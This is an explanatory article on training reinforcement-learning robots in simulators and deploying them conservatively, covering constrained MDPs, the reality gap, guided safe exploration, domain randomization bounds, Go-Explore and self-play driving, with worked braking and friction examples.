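# Exploring in simulation and deploying conservatively: how the pipeline works and where its safety assurance fails

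## Learning from dangerous mistakes in a simulator

Exploring in simulation and deploying conservatively is a strategy for training machines that learn by trial and error. The machine makes its worst mistakes in a simulator, where a crash uses only computing time, and then acts in the real world under cautious limits. The strategy belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and shifts towards the actions that scored well. It is used mainly in robotics, for speed as well as safety. Tangri and Calliess (2026) observe in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* that simulated experience is often orders of magnitude cheaper and faster to collect than real experience.

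Simulators are useful for safety because a learner that starts out ignorant has to try bad actions to find out that they are bad. In a video game, it only loses points. A legged robot is unstable by nature and, as Google Research's *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (2022) explains, will probably fall while it learns to walk, which can damage it. A laboratory can repair a robot, but it is unacceptable to let a car hit pedestrians so that it learns to avoid them.

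### Policies, rewards and costs

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose an action in each situation. For a warehouse robot, "turn left if a shelf is less than half a metre ahead" could be part of the policy. The reward is the score for doing the task, such as 10 points for each parcel delivered. Exploration means taking actions that look worse than the best known one to learn what they lead to. For example, the robot might try the narrow aisle even though the wide one has always worked.

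The designer records harm as a cost, separate from the reward. For example, the robot might incur a cost of 1 at each step in which it hits something and 0 at every other step. If the designer instead subtracted a penalty for harm from the reward, the robot could make up for the harm by earning more reward. Suppose each parcel delivered earns 10 and each collision subtracts 5. A careful robot that delivers 4 parcels an hour without hitting anything scores 40, while a reckless one that delivers 10 and hits a shelf each time scores 100 − 50 = 50, so training favours the reckless one. A low enough cap on collisions would exclude the reckless robot however many parcels it delivered. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, favour keeping cost separate from reward for this reason.

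The standard formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of the possible situations (states), the possible actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward, a cost, a discount factor γ and a cost limit *d*. The problem is to find the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} c_t\Big]\le d .$$

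Here *r* and *c* are the reward and cost at step *t*, and 𝔼 is the average over many runs. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

In this literature, a policy is "safe" if it meets the cost limit. This is a weaker standard than the ordinary meaning of the word because the limit applies to an average. With a limit of 0.1 collisions per run and no discounting, a robot that hits one shelf every ten runs is safe, and so is one that hits ten shelves in one run out of every hundred. Discounting weakens the standard further by giving later collisions less weight. At γ = 0.99, a collision at step 100 adds 0.37 to the total, while one at step 500 adds less than 0.01. The effect is smaller at γ = 0.999, where a collision at step 500 still adds 0.61.

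All these totals depend on the world in which the policy runs. The reality gap, which many papers call the sim-to-real gap, is the difference between how the simulator behaves and how the real world behaves. Sensor noise that the simulator lacks is an ordinary cause. A similar gap can open between two simulators, where it is easier to measure. The researchers behind *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) trained a drone policy in one simulator and then flew it, unchanged, along 100 trajectories in another that had more detailed physics and a separate low-level controller. The cost for missing the intended velocity differed by only 13.2%. The average depth of the drone's deepest intrusion into an obstacle went from 0.1 mm to 18.8 mm, and the worst intrusion reached 97.1 mm. Anyone who watched the velocity figures alone would have had little warning.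 (On a physical drone, in a tenth of the same test cases, the policy hit nothing.)

### The 2016 proposal

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists safe exploration among five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. Amodei and colleagues noted that common exploration methods make no attempt to avoid danger. Some simply pick an action at random from time to time. A controller that decides ten times a second and acts at random one time in ten takes about sixty random actions a minute, which would be dangerous in a helicopter. More sophisticated methods follow one exploratory plan over many steps. Amodei and colleagues thought these could do even greater harm, since a bad plan can be more insidious than scattered random moves.

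Engineers often avoid the problem by hard-coding rules against specific dangers. For example, a helicopter's program can override the learned policy and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every danger for a system that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation.

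"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests "simulated exploration" as one of several approaches. The system would "learn about danger in simulation" and then follow a more conservative policy in the real world. Another example in the paper shows why this might work. Someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and it takes very little prior knowledge to see which is safer. A simulator is a way for the system to get that prior knowledge before it acts in the real world. Engineers now have several ways to make the real-world policy conservative. One is a pessimism penalty, an extra cost in training wherever the simulator's predictions are uncertain. Another is a shield, a separate controller that overrides the policy when it judges the next action unsafe.

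Amodei and colleagues expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, because simulators cannot perfectly capture many complex situations. In their proposal, the system keeps exploring and learning in the real world, but with a more cautious policy. They gave no algorithm or experiment for this. They also left open how to update a policy safely when the simulated experience is imperfect and the accurate, real experience comes from a different policy.

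### A guide and a student

Seven years later, *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) made the division between the two settings explicit by training two policies. The guide learns in a controlled environment, such as a simulator, where safety violations do not matter. The student then learns the target task, where violations do matter, under the guide's protection.

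The guide is trained on the cost and a substitute reward for the distance it covers at each step, never on the reward of the eventual task, so it learns to roam widely while keeping under the cost limit. When Yang and colleagues instead trained a guide only to vary its actions as much as possible, it was also safe, but it covered less ground, and its students needed more interactions to become good at their task.

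A roaming guide cannot do the student's job because its inputs may include its own position and a threat's position but nothing about the goal, so the student is a new policy. The student earns extra reward for actions that the guide would probably have chosen. The weight on this imitation reward rises while the student's costs are over the limit and falls once they are under it. Under a rescue rule, the student starts each run in control, but after the first step with a cost above zero, the guide takes over until the run ends.

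The rescue therefore begins only after something unsafe has happened. Yang and colleagues can accept this because their limit applies to the total over a run and allows a few unsafe actions. The same rule would act too late for a hazard that must not occur even once.

Yang and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, on maps with one, four and eight hazards, and repeated each experiment ten times. Only two methods stayed safe throughout training on the target task: the guide with the rescue rule, and another method that was given an expert policy for the target task. Policies that learned from scratch broke the safety limit early in training on the two easier maps and never became safe on the hardest. Pre-training a single policy to be safe and then letting it learn the task did not improve safety, and they suspect that such a policy adapts badly when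 the reward changes. Fading the guide out on a fixed schedule instead of using the rescue rule did not keep the agent safe on the harder tasks.

All of this, including the "real" target task, took place in simulation. Yang and colleagues prove that any policy that is safe in the controlled environment is also safe in the target environment, provided that both offer the same actions, the controlled environment has an equal or stricter cost limit, and the mapping between the two preserves expected future cost. This last condition amounts to assuming that there is no reality gap as far as harm is concerned. They acknowledge as a limitation that if the cost function or the distribution of runs changes, the guide's training may carry no useful safety information. Zubia et al. (2025) address this weakness in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They first make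 the agent robust in the controlled environment, and they report policies that remain safe after transfer to environments with changed dynamics.

### Three claims about safety

Calling such a system safe can mean that it does no harm while learning, that it is safe when first used in the real world, or that it stays safe for as long as it is used. Discussions often conflate these claims, though the arguments for them are quite different.

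Mistakes made while learning in a simulator cannot cause real harm, however crude the simulator is. A simulated car that hits a simulated pedestrian injures nobody. This guarantee no longer holds once learning moves to real equipment. *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) warns that a robot can damage itself while it adapts a simulator-trained policy to real conditions.

A policy can keep to its cost limit in simulation and break it in reality, and more practice in the same simulator will not reveal the difference. Showing that it will be safe when first deployed therefore requires a further argument about this reality gap. The gap matters most in zero-shot transfer, where engineers deploy a simulator-trained policy in the real world with no further training there. Domain randomization, which trains the policy across many simulators with randomly drawn parameters, is a practical response,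 though As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, describe it as prone to unsafe behaviour. Tangri and Calliess object that such methods do not certify a specific policy for the specific environment where it will be deployed. A good real-world trial does not establish safety everywhere either. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cautions that success under calibrated conditions does not guarantee transfer to untested environments.

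Safety over the whole period of use is harder still, because engineers replace policies and each replacement adds a new risk. Suppose that every replacement has a 1% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others. After 100 replacements, the chance that at least one was unsafe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Tangri and Calliess designed their method for this situation, and they seek a single bound on the probability that any policy they ever deploy breaks the limit. However, they model the real environment as one fixed CMDP, so the bound covers bad updates but not a good policy that becomes unsafe as the world slowly changes.

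### Freezing the deployed policy

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) argues that training in a sandbox, a safe and isolated environment, leaves risk after deployment for three reasons. No simulation models every relevant feature of the world, so some policies that succeed in simulation will fail outside it. Designers will also want the system to keep learning once it is deployed, which means more non-optimal acts, some of which would be catastrophic. Finally, the deployed system would be learning from data that its designers do not control. Barrington's example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned racism from its conversations with people. Barrington proposes training systems with absolute prohibitions on certain acts, whatever value those acts might produce.

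Engineers can address the worries about continued learning and uncontrolled data more simply by freezing the deployed policy and training its successor only in the simulator. In Tangri and Calliess's method, they train a candidate in simulation, freeze it, test it against data from the policy now in service, promote or reject it, and then repeat the cycle. A car with a frozen policy will not experiment with new ways of passing cyclists, and its encounters with other road users cannot change its policy.

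Freezing a policy does not close the gap between the simulator and the real world, and in one respect it makes the problem worse, because the policy can no longer learn from its mistakes. If it learned something false about wet roads in the simulator, it will act on that error every time it rains, even after the car has skidded.

Freezing also leaves some exploration in place. Tangri and Calliess assess a candidate policy by reweighting the deployed policy's recorded actions according to how likely each policy was to take them. This works only if the deployed policy has some probability of taking any action the candidate might take. Some variation in real behaviour therefore has to remain, which fits the 2016 caveat.

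When freezing has too many drawbacks, learning in reality can continue behind a safeguard. Wendl and colleagues start with a conservative policy, trained in a simulator or on old data, and let a newer policy learn on the real machine. Before each action, their algorithm adds the cost of the run so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come if the machine took that action and the conservative policy then took over. If the sum reaches the limit, the conservative policy acts instead. For example, if the limit is 5, the cost so far is 3 and the estimate is 2.5, the conservative policy acts because the sum is 5.5. The switch thus depends on predicted cost, whereas Yang and colleagues' rescue rule applies only after the first actual cost. Wendl and colleagues tested their method on a remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres to reach its goal, starting from a simulator-trained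 policy. Over five repetitions, the car ended with roughly twice the reward of its starting policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout learning.

Their guarantee assumes that the conservative policy is already safe in the real world. Tangri and Calliess also require a safe initial policy. Either it must be safe by construction, or engineers must verify it by running it in the real world before anyone has confirmed that it is safe.

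## Building the simulator and choosing what to vary

All of these safeguards need a policy that is already safe when it first acts in the real world, and that policy is often trained in a simulator. Engineers can make it more likely to be safe by making the simulator more accurate. They can also accept the simulator's errors and train the policy to cope with many possible worlds. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2026) recommends doing both, first reducing the reality gap as far as possible and then training the policy to cope with what remains.

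### Where simulators go wrong

Aljalbout and colleagues treat the reality gap as many smaller gaps with separate causes. They distinguish it from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's average reward in the simulator and its average reward in reality. For example, the wrong wallpaper in a simulator is part of the reality gap, but it doesn't affect the performance of a robot without a camera. They regard the performance gap as the one to minimize, because nobody can remove the reality gap entirely. Minimizing the performance gap is not quite enough for safety, since a policy can earn the same average reward in simulation and reality and still do more harm in one of them.

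Many of the errors are in the dynamics, the rules for how things move. Most simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid, while real robot arms bend and vibrate under load. Contact is especially hard to model. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and two surfaces can stick, slip and separate. Simulators need to run fast, so their designers use simpler models, such as contact at single points or an imaginary spring between the surfaces. A gripper trained on such a model may drop objects that slip in ways the simulation didn't include. Even a good model can have the wrong parameter values, and values that were once right become wrong as parts wear and motors heat up. Engineers can fit the values to measurements, add a learned correction to the model, or run the robot slowly enough that the errors matter less.

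Motors and their electronics add further errors. A simulated motor usually delivers the commanded torque immediately and in full. A real one responds late, has play in its gears and may not react at all to very small commands. Manufacturers also build filters and protective limits into the hardware, often without giving customers access to them. Maximum torque also falls with battery voltage, which drops when the robot accelerates hard. How much a delay matters depends on the machine and the length of the delay. A car at 10 m/s travels 5 mm during a half-millisecond delay in the motor electronics, but a metre during a tenth-of-a-second delay in the software. To reduce these errors, engineers measure the delays and add them to the simulator, run the same control software at the same rate in simulation and on the robot, and choose motors that behave consistently.

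Simulated sensor readings have too little noise or the wrong kind. Many simulators add random noise of a fixed size to each reading, but the errors of a real depth camera grow with distance, depend on the surface and leave holes at the edges of objects. Colour images are particularly hard to imitate, so many teams give the policy depth images or point clouds, which differ less between simulator and reality. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) describes another remedy, domain adaptation, in which a program makes simulated images look like real ones while keeping the content that matters for the task.

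People are even harder to simulate. A simulated pedestrian typically follows a fixed pattern of movement with a few basic reactions, and a policy can learn to rely on reactions that real pedestrians do not have. Aljalbout and colleagues offer no remedy specific to human behaviour. Engineers can vary it at random too, but nobody knows how to specify the range of things a pedestrian might do, whereas a range for friction takes only two numbers.

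Safety mechanisms can widen the gap between simulation and reality. Real robots often have virtual walls they may not cross, or a routine that brings them gradually to a stop when communication fails. Simulators rarely include these. A policy trained without such a mechanism may not respond properly when it activates, so engineers who add one to the real robot should add it to the simulator too.

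### Fitting the simulator to measurements

System identification means choosing the simulator's parameters so that it reproduces real measurements. In one simple version, engineers record the real machine's actions and the states that follow, replay the same actions in the simulator, and compare. If ξ stands for the parameters (masses, friction, delays), the mismatch over *T* steps is

$$\mathcal{E}(\xi)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert s_t^{\text{sim}}(\xi)-s_t^{\text{real}}\big\rVert^2 .$$

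Aljalbout and colleagues present this replay error as an easy check on a simulator. It can also be used to fit the simulator, by searching for the ξ that minimizes it.

Training on one accurate simulator is attractive because the policy doesn't have to work across a range of possible dynamics. Control theory gives this approach some support. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) summarizes known results for linear systems with quadratic costs, a standard test case. When engineers treat the model fitted to *N* measurements as though it were true, the resulting controller's excess cost falls in proportion to 1/*N*. In existing analyses of robust control, which plans for the worst case, it falls only as 1/√*N*. A hundred times more data therefore cuts the excess cost by a factor of 100 with the first method, but only by a factor of 10 according to the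 analyses of robust control. These rates apply when data is plentiful, so they are little help in judging which controller is safer after ten minutes of measurement.

Sometimes the available kind of data can't settle the parameters, however much of it is collected. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a robot that pushes a block across a table. If the block resists, it may be heavy, or the table may be rough. Pushing the block at a steady speed takes a force equal to the friction coefficient × mass × *g*, so a 2 kg block with a coefficient of 0.3 and a 1 kg block with a coefficient of 0.6 both need 5.9 newtons. Simulators built with either pair of values would fit a recording of the push equally well, but they would predict different forces for lifting the block.

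The same problem is worse for safety, because careful operators produce uninformative data. A driver who never brakes harder than 2 m/s² needs a friction coefficient of only about 0.2. In a simple model where the tyres either grip or slide, a year of such driving fits coefficients of 0.3 and 0.9 equally well. The recordings would show the road's friction only if the driver had braked hard enough to skid.

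Fitting also fails when the model has the wrong form. For example, no stiffness setting will make a rigid-body model behave like a soft gripper. Engineers can then train a network to predict the difference between simulated and real behaviour, and add its output to the simulator's prediction. Aljalbout and colleagues describe several of these residual models, including one by Bauersfeld and colleagues that supplies the forces a standard aerodynamic model misses when a quadrotor flies fast.

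### Training across a range

With domain randomization, engineers instead treat the friction as unknown. They choose a range that probably contains the true value and draw a new value from it for every training run. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) says the range should be broad enough to include real-world conditions. In uniform domain randomization, every value in the range is equally likely.

What to vary depends on the task. According to *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026), engineers typically vary masses and geometries when motion matters, and textures, lighting and the camera's field of view when vision matters. Sadeghi and Levine trained quadrotor controllers entirely on scenes with heavily randomized rendering. For a robot hand, OpenAI varied both friction and the look of objects.

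This method needs no real recordings, and Aljalbout and colleagues say it saves engineers a lot of painstaking calibration. But engineers still have to do some calibration and choose the range of variation. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* that engineers usually build and calibrate a fairly close simulator first, so that the random variations around it cover the real system.

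A braking vehicle shows what hangs on that choice. Ignoring reaction time, a vehicle at speed *v* on a road with friction μ stops in a distance of

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g},\qquad g = 9.81\ \text{m/s}^2 .$$

A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) needs 5.7 m to stop on a dry road with friction 0.9 and 12.7 m on a wet one with friction 0.4. Suppose engineers train it on friction values from 0.4 to 0.9, and it learns to leave 12.7 m for braking before any obstacle, which is enough for every road in that range. On a road with friction 0.3, it needs 17.0 m. It brakes fully for the whole 12.7 m and still hits the obstacle at √(100 − 2 × 0.3 × 9.81 × 12.74), or about 5 m/s.

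| Friction | Distance needed from 10 m/s | Impact speed if the vehicle leaves 12.7 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.7 m | none |
| 0.4 | 12.7 m | none |
| 0.3 | 17.0 m | 5.0 m/s |
| 0.2 | 25.5 m | 7.1 m/s |
| 0.1 | 51.0 m | 8.7 m/s |

The range was off by only 0.1, yet the vehicle hits the obstacle at half its original speed. Its training record would not have revealed this risk, because the vehicle had never hit anything in training.

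Widening the range down to 0.3 would prevent this crash, but a vehicle that cannot distinguish between road surfaces would then have to leave 17.0 m everywhere, three times what a dry road requires. Because the distance grows as 1/μ, each further step adds more than the last. Going from 0.4 to 0.3 adds 4.2 m, while going from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 25.5 m. At 0.1, a delivery vehicle would be safe on ice, but it would need 51 m of empty road ahead at 36 km/h, which would make it nearly useless in a city.

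A wider range does not guarantee the extra caution, because the training maximizes an average. If friction is uniform between 0.3 and 0.9, only one run in six falls below 0.4. A policy that still leaves 12.7 m will collide in at most that sixth of the runs, and if the cost assigned to a collision is low enough, the time saved in the other runs will outweigh the collisions. The cost and the cost limit determine how strongly the policy learns to avoid the dangers that the range exposes it to.

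### How much a randomized policy can lose

The vehicle could escape much of this trade-off if it knew how slippery the road was. Chen and colleagues made this idea precise. They model the simulator as a set of *M* candidate worlds with the same states, actions and rewards but different probabilities for what each action leads to. One of them is the real world, and nobody knows which. At the start of each run, domain randomization draws a world ℳ at random, and the policy has to collect what reward it can over *H* steps without being told which world it is in. Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the best possible policy for this game,

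$$\pi_{\text{DR}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}}\big[V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}}\big],$$

where *V* is the total expected reward of policy π in world ℳ. They then bound how much reward it loses in the real world ℳ\* compared with the best policy for that world:

$$\text{loss}=V^{*}_{\mathcal{M}^*}-V^{\pi_{\text{DR}}}_{\mathcal{M}^*}.$$

They call this quantity the sim-to-real gap, but "transfer loss" is clearer because it measures lost reward, not the difference between the simulator and the real world. It cannot exceed *H*.

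The best policy for this game needs a memory. The present state is enough for a policy in a single known world, but not when several worlds are possible, because a car on a wet road and a car on a dry one can have the same position and speed. The two cars respond differently to firm braking, so a policy that remembers the last such response can leave 5.7 m on the dry road and 17.0 m on the slippery one. Chen and colleagues show that without memory the loss can grow in proportion to the length of the run, however good the training. Engineers often provide the memory with a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next.

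With memory, the bounds are much better. If any two of the candidate worlds differ clearly in at least one situation, the loss grows only with powers of the logarithm of *H*, and with the cube of *M*. If some worlds are nearly indistinguishable, the bound is

$$O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}\right),$$

where *D* is a limit on the expected number of steps that the system needs to get from any state to any other. Leaving the logarithm aside, a run a hundred times longer loses ten times as much in total and a tenth as much per step. Chen and colleagues also prove that any policy must lose at least on the order of √(*DMH*) in some set of worlds, so the growth with √*H* is unavoidable. These formulas leave out constant factors. They show how the loss scales, and an engineer cannot use them to calculate the loss of a particular robot.

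In the proof, part of the dependence on *M* comes from using an average loss to bound the loss in a single world. Suppose a simple policy first tests its surroundings to work out which world it is in, then does the best thing for that world, and loses at most *C* in every candidate. The randomized policy has the highest average reward of all policies, so its average loss is also at most *C*. In the worst case, though, it loses nothing in *M* − 1 of the worlds and *M* × *C* in the last one, which may be the real one. With 100 candidates and *C* = 2, the guarantee for the real world is a loss of at most 200.

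Friction can take infinitely many values, so counting candidates no longer works. Chen and colleagues replace 1/*M* with the probability that a random draw lands close to the real world, and divide the main term of the bound by that probability. Suppose the true friction is 0.6 and "close" means within 0.05. A uniform draw from 0.4 to 0.9 lands close 20% of the time, and one from 0.1 to 0.9 only 12.5% of the time, so the wider range makes that term 1.6 times larger. But if the true friction is 0.3, a draw from the narrow range never lands close, and the bound gives no guarantee. Each additional uncertain parameter lowers the probability further. With five independent parameters, each with a 20% chance of being close, the chance that all five are close is about 1 in 3,000.

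All of these results assume that the real world is in the candidate set. A set in which every object is rigid, for example, does not contain a world with soft objects. The results also assume that the hidden parameters stay the same for a whole run, so they cover a wet road but not a patch of ice halfway along a dry one. They further assume a finite number of actions, although most robots choose from a continuous range of forces. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that all the bounds on this loss known to its authors need that condition. Linear systems are a partial exception. *Learning When to Stop* credits Fujinami and colleagues with showing that, in these systems, domain randomization uses data as efficiently as any method can once there is enough of it.

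For safety, the most troubling assumption is the existence of *D*. It requires that the system can get from any state to any other, which Chen and colleagues find natural for a mechanical arm that can always swing back. The assumption fails when a crash kills a pedestrian, because no sequence of actions can undo the death. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption, the transfer loss can grow in proportion to *H*, which is the worst possible result. Their policy can find out which world it is in by trying things because every mistake is reversible. The theory therefore supports domain randomization best where mistakes do little lasting harm, and in those cases nobody needs a simulator for safety.

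### Letting real data set the range

Uniform randomization ignores any recordings that already exist. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization*, study a way to use them. Offline domain randomization takes a fixed set of *N* recorded steps from the real system, each consisting of a state *s*, an action *a* and the next state *s′*, and fits a bell-shaped distribution over the simulator's parameters to them. The fitted distribution is the one that makes the recordings most probable:

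$$\hat{\phi}=\arg\max_{\phi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\big[P_\xi(s'_i\mid s_i,a_i)\big].$$

φ is the centre and spread of the distribution, and the expectation is the average probability that simulators drawn from it assign to what actually happened at step *i*. Training then proceeds as before, with simulators drawn from the fitted distribution. Collecting the data doesn't require running a half-trained policy on the real machine. Fickinger and colleagues report that DROPO, an earlier algorithm of this kind by Tiboni and colleagues, beat uniform randomization in zero-shot transfer on standard benchmarks.

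They also tighten the bound for uniform randomization when the candidate worlds are clearly distinct, from what they report as *M*³ log³(*MH*) to *M*³ log(*MH*). The *M*³ factor remains, so doubling the number of candidates still multiplies the bound by slightly more than eight.

Their main theorems show that as the amount of real data *N* grows, the centre of the fitted distribution converges to the true parameters and its spread shrinks to zero. With unlimited data, offline randomization therefore becomes system identification. Its advantage comes when there are enough recordings to rule out most of a hand-chosen range but too few to trust a single value. One danger in that case is that the distribution narrows too early, and the first version of the paper proposed a modified DROPO with a bonus for keeping it wide.

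The argument about uneven losses shows why concentration should help. If the fitted distribution puts half its weight on the true world, the loss there is at most *C* divided by one half. In the example with 100 candidates, this lowers the bound from 200 to 4. The first version of the paper used similar reasoning to claim an improvement by a factor of up to *M*. The current version omits that claim and keeps the convergence results, which show that the weight eventually concentrates on the true world but not how many hours of recording this takes.

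The recordings also have to be informative. Fickinger and colleagues prove that when the recordings are uninformative, the method converges to the set of all parameter distributions that explain the data equally well, and it may settle on any of them. For the gentle driver, that set includes friction 0.3 and friction 0.9. An engineer who sees a narrow distribution around 0.8 could easily mistake it for knowledge of the road when it reflects only how the driver brakes. Ordinary logs contain few emergencies, so it would be better to keep a wide range for any parameter that matters mainly in emergencies, even if the fit suggests a narrow one.

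Fickinger and colleagues also consider a real world that lies outside the set of simulators. Let Δ be the largest difference, over all situations and actions, between the real and fitted simulator's probabilities of what happens next, on a scale from 0 to 1. The transfer loss is then at most the loss within the fitted simulator plus 2*H*²Δ. (The theorem states 4*H*²Δ, but the proof gives the smaller figure.) For a run of 100 steps, the extra term is 20 out of a possible 100 when Δ = 0.001. At Δ = 0.005 it reaches 100, and the bound guarantees nothing. More recordings can shrink the term only until the fitted simulator is the best approximation in the set. On long runs, this worst-case bound is therefore useful only if the real world is very close to the set.

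### Scanned scenes and learned world models

Engineers can also use real data to build the simulator itself. They can reconstruct a room's shape from photographs or video and render it from new angles with high fidelity. This removes errors caused by tidy, generic scenery, such as a robot getting lost because no real kitchen looks like the simulated one. Examples in Aljalbout and colleagues' survey include PhysTwin (2025), which reconstructs deformable objects from videos, and Scalable Real2Sim (2025), which produces simulated objects with physical properties by having a robot pick up and place the real ones.

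A scan records surfaces but misses most of the properties that matter for contact. Methods for inferring how parts move have made some progress, but Aljalbout and colleagues still see a considerable gap to reality, particularly for joints that nobody moved during the recording. A cupboard door that stays shut throughout the video may be reconstructed as part of the wall. Some methods produce a whole object from a single photograph by relying on what similar objects look like, so the far side is a guess. A scanned kitchen can therefore look convincing while its friction and mass values are no more accurate than before, and engineers still have to measure or randomize them.

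Learned world models replace the hand-written physics with a network trained on real recordings. The network predicts what will happen after each action, and the policy trains on these predictions. Because it learns from real data, the network can in principle pick up effects that engineers didn't think to write down, such as worn gears or a sagging battery. Aljalbout and colleagues think this could narrow the reality gap. They also say that world models bring new problems, because they need a lot of data, generalize poorly to new environments and accumulate errors over long predictions. An error that grew by 1% at each step would be 2.7 times its original size after 100 steps and about 21,000 times after 1,000. Video models, which predict images, also have trouble keeping a scene consistent over time and physically plausible.

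Conventional simulators also make errors, but their errors are easier to vary on purpose. Engineers worried about ice can lower the friction setting from 0.4 to 0.1 without having driven on ice. A purely learned model may contain nothing that corresponds to friction. To make it represent a slippery road, engineers would need recordings from slippery roads, including some of vehicles that failed to stop. Aljalbout and colleagues expect the two approaches to merge, with conventional simulators supplying some of the training data for world models.

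## Exploring in the simulator without learning its errors

In a simulator, a learner can drive thousands of cars at once and crash most of them, which nobody would allow in reality. Engineers can save the exact state of the simulated world, let the learner try something, and then restore that state. They can also use a second program to search for situations in which the policy fails. These methods make exploration faster and more thorough, but a thorough search also finds the places where the simulator is wrong.

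### Going back to a saved state

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) designed Go-Explore, an algorithm built around saved states, for tasks in which reward is rare or misleading. One of their examples is a robot that searches a disaster area for survivors. Most attempts find nobody, and if the designer also penalizes damage to the robot, early exploration brings mainly penalties, so the robot may learn not to explore.

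Most learners explore by adding random actions to their current policy, which makes distant places hard to revisit. If 1% of actions are random, the chance of completing a precise 500-step route without a single random action is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Go-Explore avoids this by returning first and exploring afterwards. Its first phase repeats a short cycle, which Ecoffet and colleagues tested on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge:

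1. Choose a situation from an archive of those already reached, with a preference for promising ones, such as those rarely visited.
2. Restore the game to the saved state for that situation.
3. Take up to 100 random actions, each with a 95% chance of repeating the one before.
4. Add any new situation to the archive, together with its saved state and the route to it. If the situation is already there, keep whichever route scored more, or the shorter one if the scores are equal.

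The basic version decides whether two situations are the same by shrinking each screen to a greyscale image of 11 × 8 pixels and comparing the images. The first phase uses no neural network. Restoring saved states, instead of replaying the actions that led to them, cut the number of simulated steps at least tenfold.

This phase produces a fixed list of actions, which works only if the game behaves identically every time. The second phase therefore trains a neural network with noise added to the game. The network starts near the end of a recorded route and practises until it scores at least as well as the recording. The starting point then moves back a little, and the process repeats until the network starts from the beginning. Only 40% of these training attempts succeeded with one recorded route, but all five succeeded with ten routes at once, and the resulting policies averaged 43,763 points,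 against 34,900 for human experts.

Ecoffet and colleagues describe a weakness they call the busy-highway problem. Suppose an agent can reach its goal by running across a highway or by taking a longer route over a bridge, and only one run across in a hundred succeeds. After 500 attempts, the search has a 99.3% chance of having found a successful run. With the randomness switched off, that run succeeds on every replay, and the archive keeps it because it is shorter than the bridge route. The second phase then fails, because no policy can cross reliably once the traffic varies. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest giving the second phase more routes, including some that use the bridge. The failure is visible if the added noise affects the traffic, but the policy might pass if the noise affected only the agent's legs.

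One proposal for robots is to solve the task in a simulator without randomness, make the solution robust in a noisy simulator, and only then transfer it to the real world. Only the first two steps were tested, using games.

### Searching for failures

Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest using the algorithm to search for "diverse simulated catastrophes", in addition to or instead of reward. Engineers could then use the collection to train agents that act more carefully in the real world, especially while they are still learning. A search that only maximizes crashes could keep repeating one easy crash, but an archive of different situations would also keep the rare ones. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, similarly suggests using evolutionary methods that favour variety to generate test scenarios that expose rare failures. Neither paper reports an experiment on this.

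An adversary can also take part in training. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes earlier work in which a teacher policy learns to create driving scenarios that are hard for a student policy but still solvable. If the scenarios didn't have to be solvable, the teacher could put a pedestrian one metre in front of a car travelling at 10 m/s, which needs 5.7 m to stop even on a dry road. The student would then learn nothing useful, or it would learn to drive very slowly everywhere.

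### Driving among copies

In self-play, the other agents in the simulator are copies of the policy being trained. *TerraZero* (2026) describes this as an automatic curriculum, since the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves. The largest demonstration for driving is *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), in which Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple built Gigaflow, a simulator that runs 38,400 worlds in parallel on eight graphics processors. One training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days.

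The agents learn in unscripted situations. The simulator places up to 150 of them at random on one of eight maps, which it randomly stretches and flips, and gives each a random destination. One neural network controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. Each agent has its own randomly drawn reward weights, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights and a few will drive against the traffic. Each agent's input includes its own weights but not those of the others, and it has to handle whatever they do. Most driving is uneventful, so the training discards up to 80% of the experience and keeps the moments when an action turned out better or worse than expected.

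The agents had to make a great many mistakes before they learned to drive well. In one test, an obstruction forced several highway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million simulated steps of training, the agents still drove out of their lanes and crashed. It took 100 billion steps, or about 90 million km, for all the agents to get through the merge reliably.

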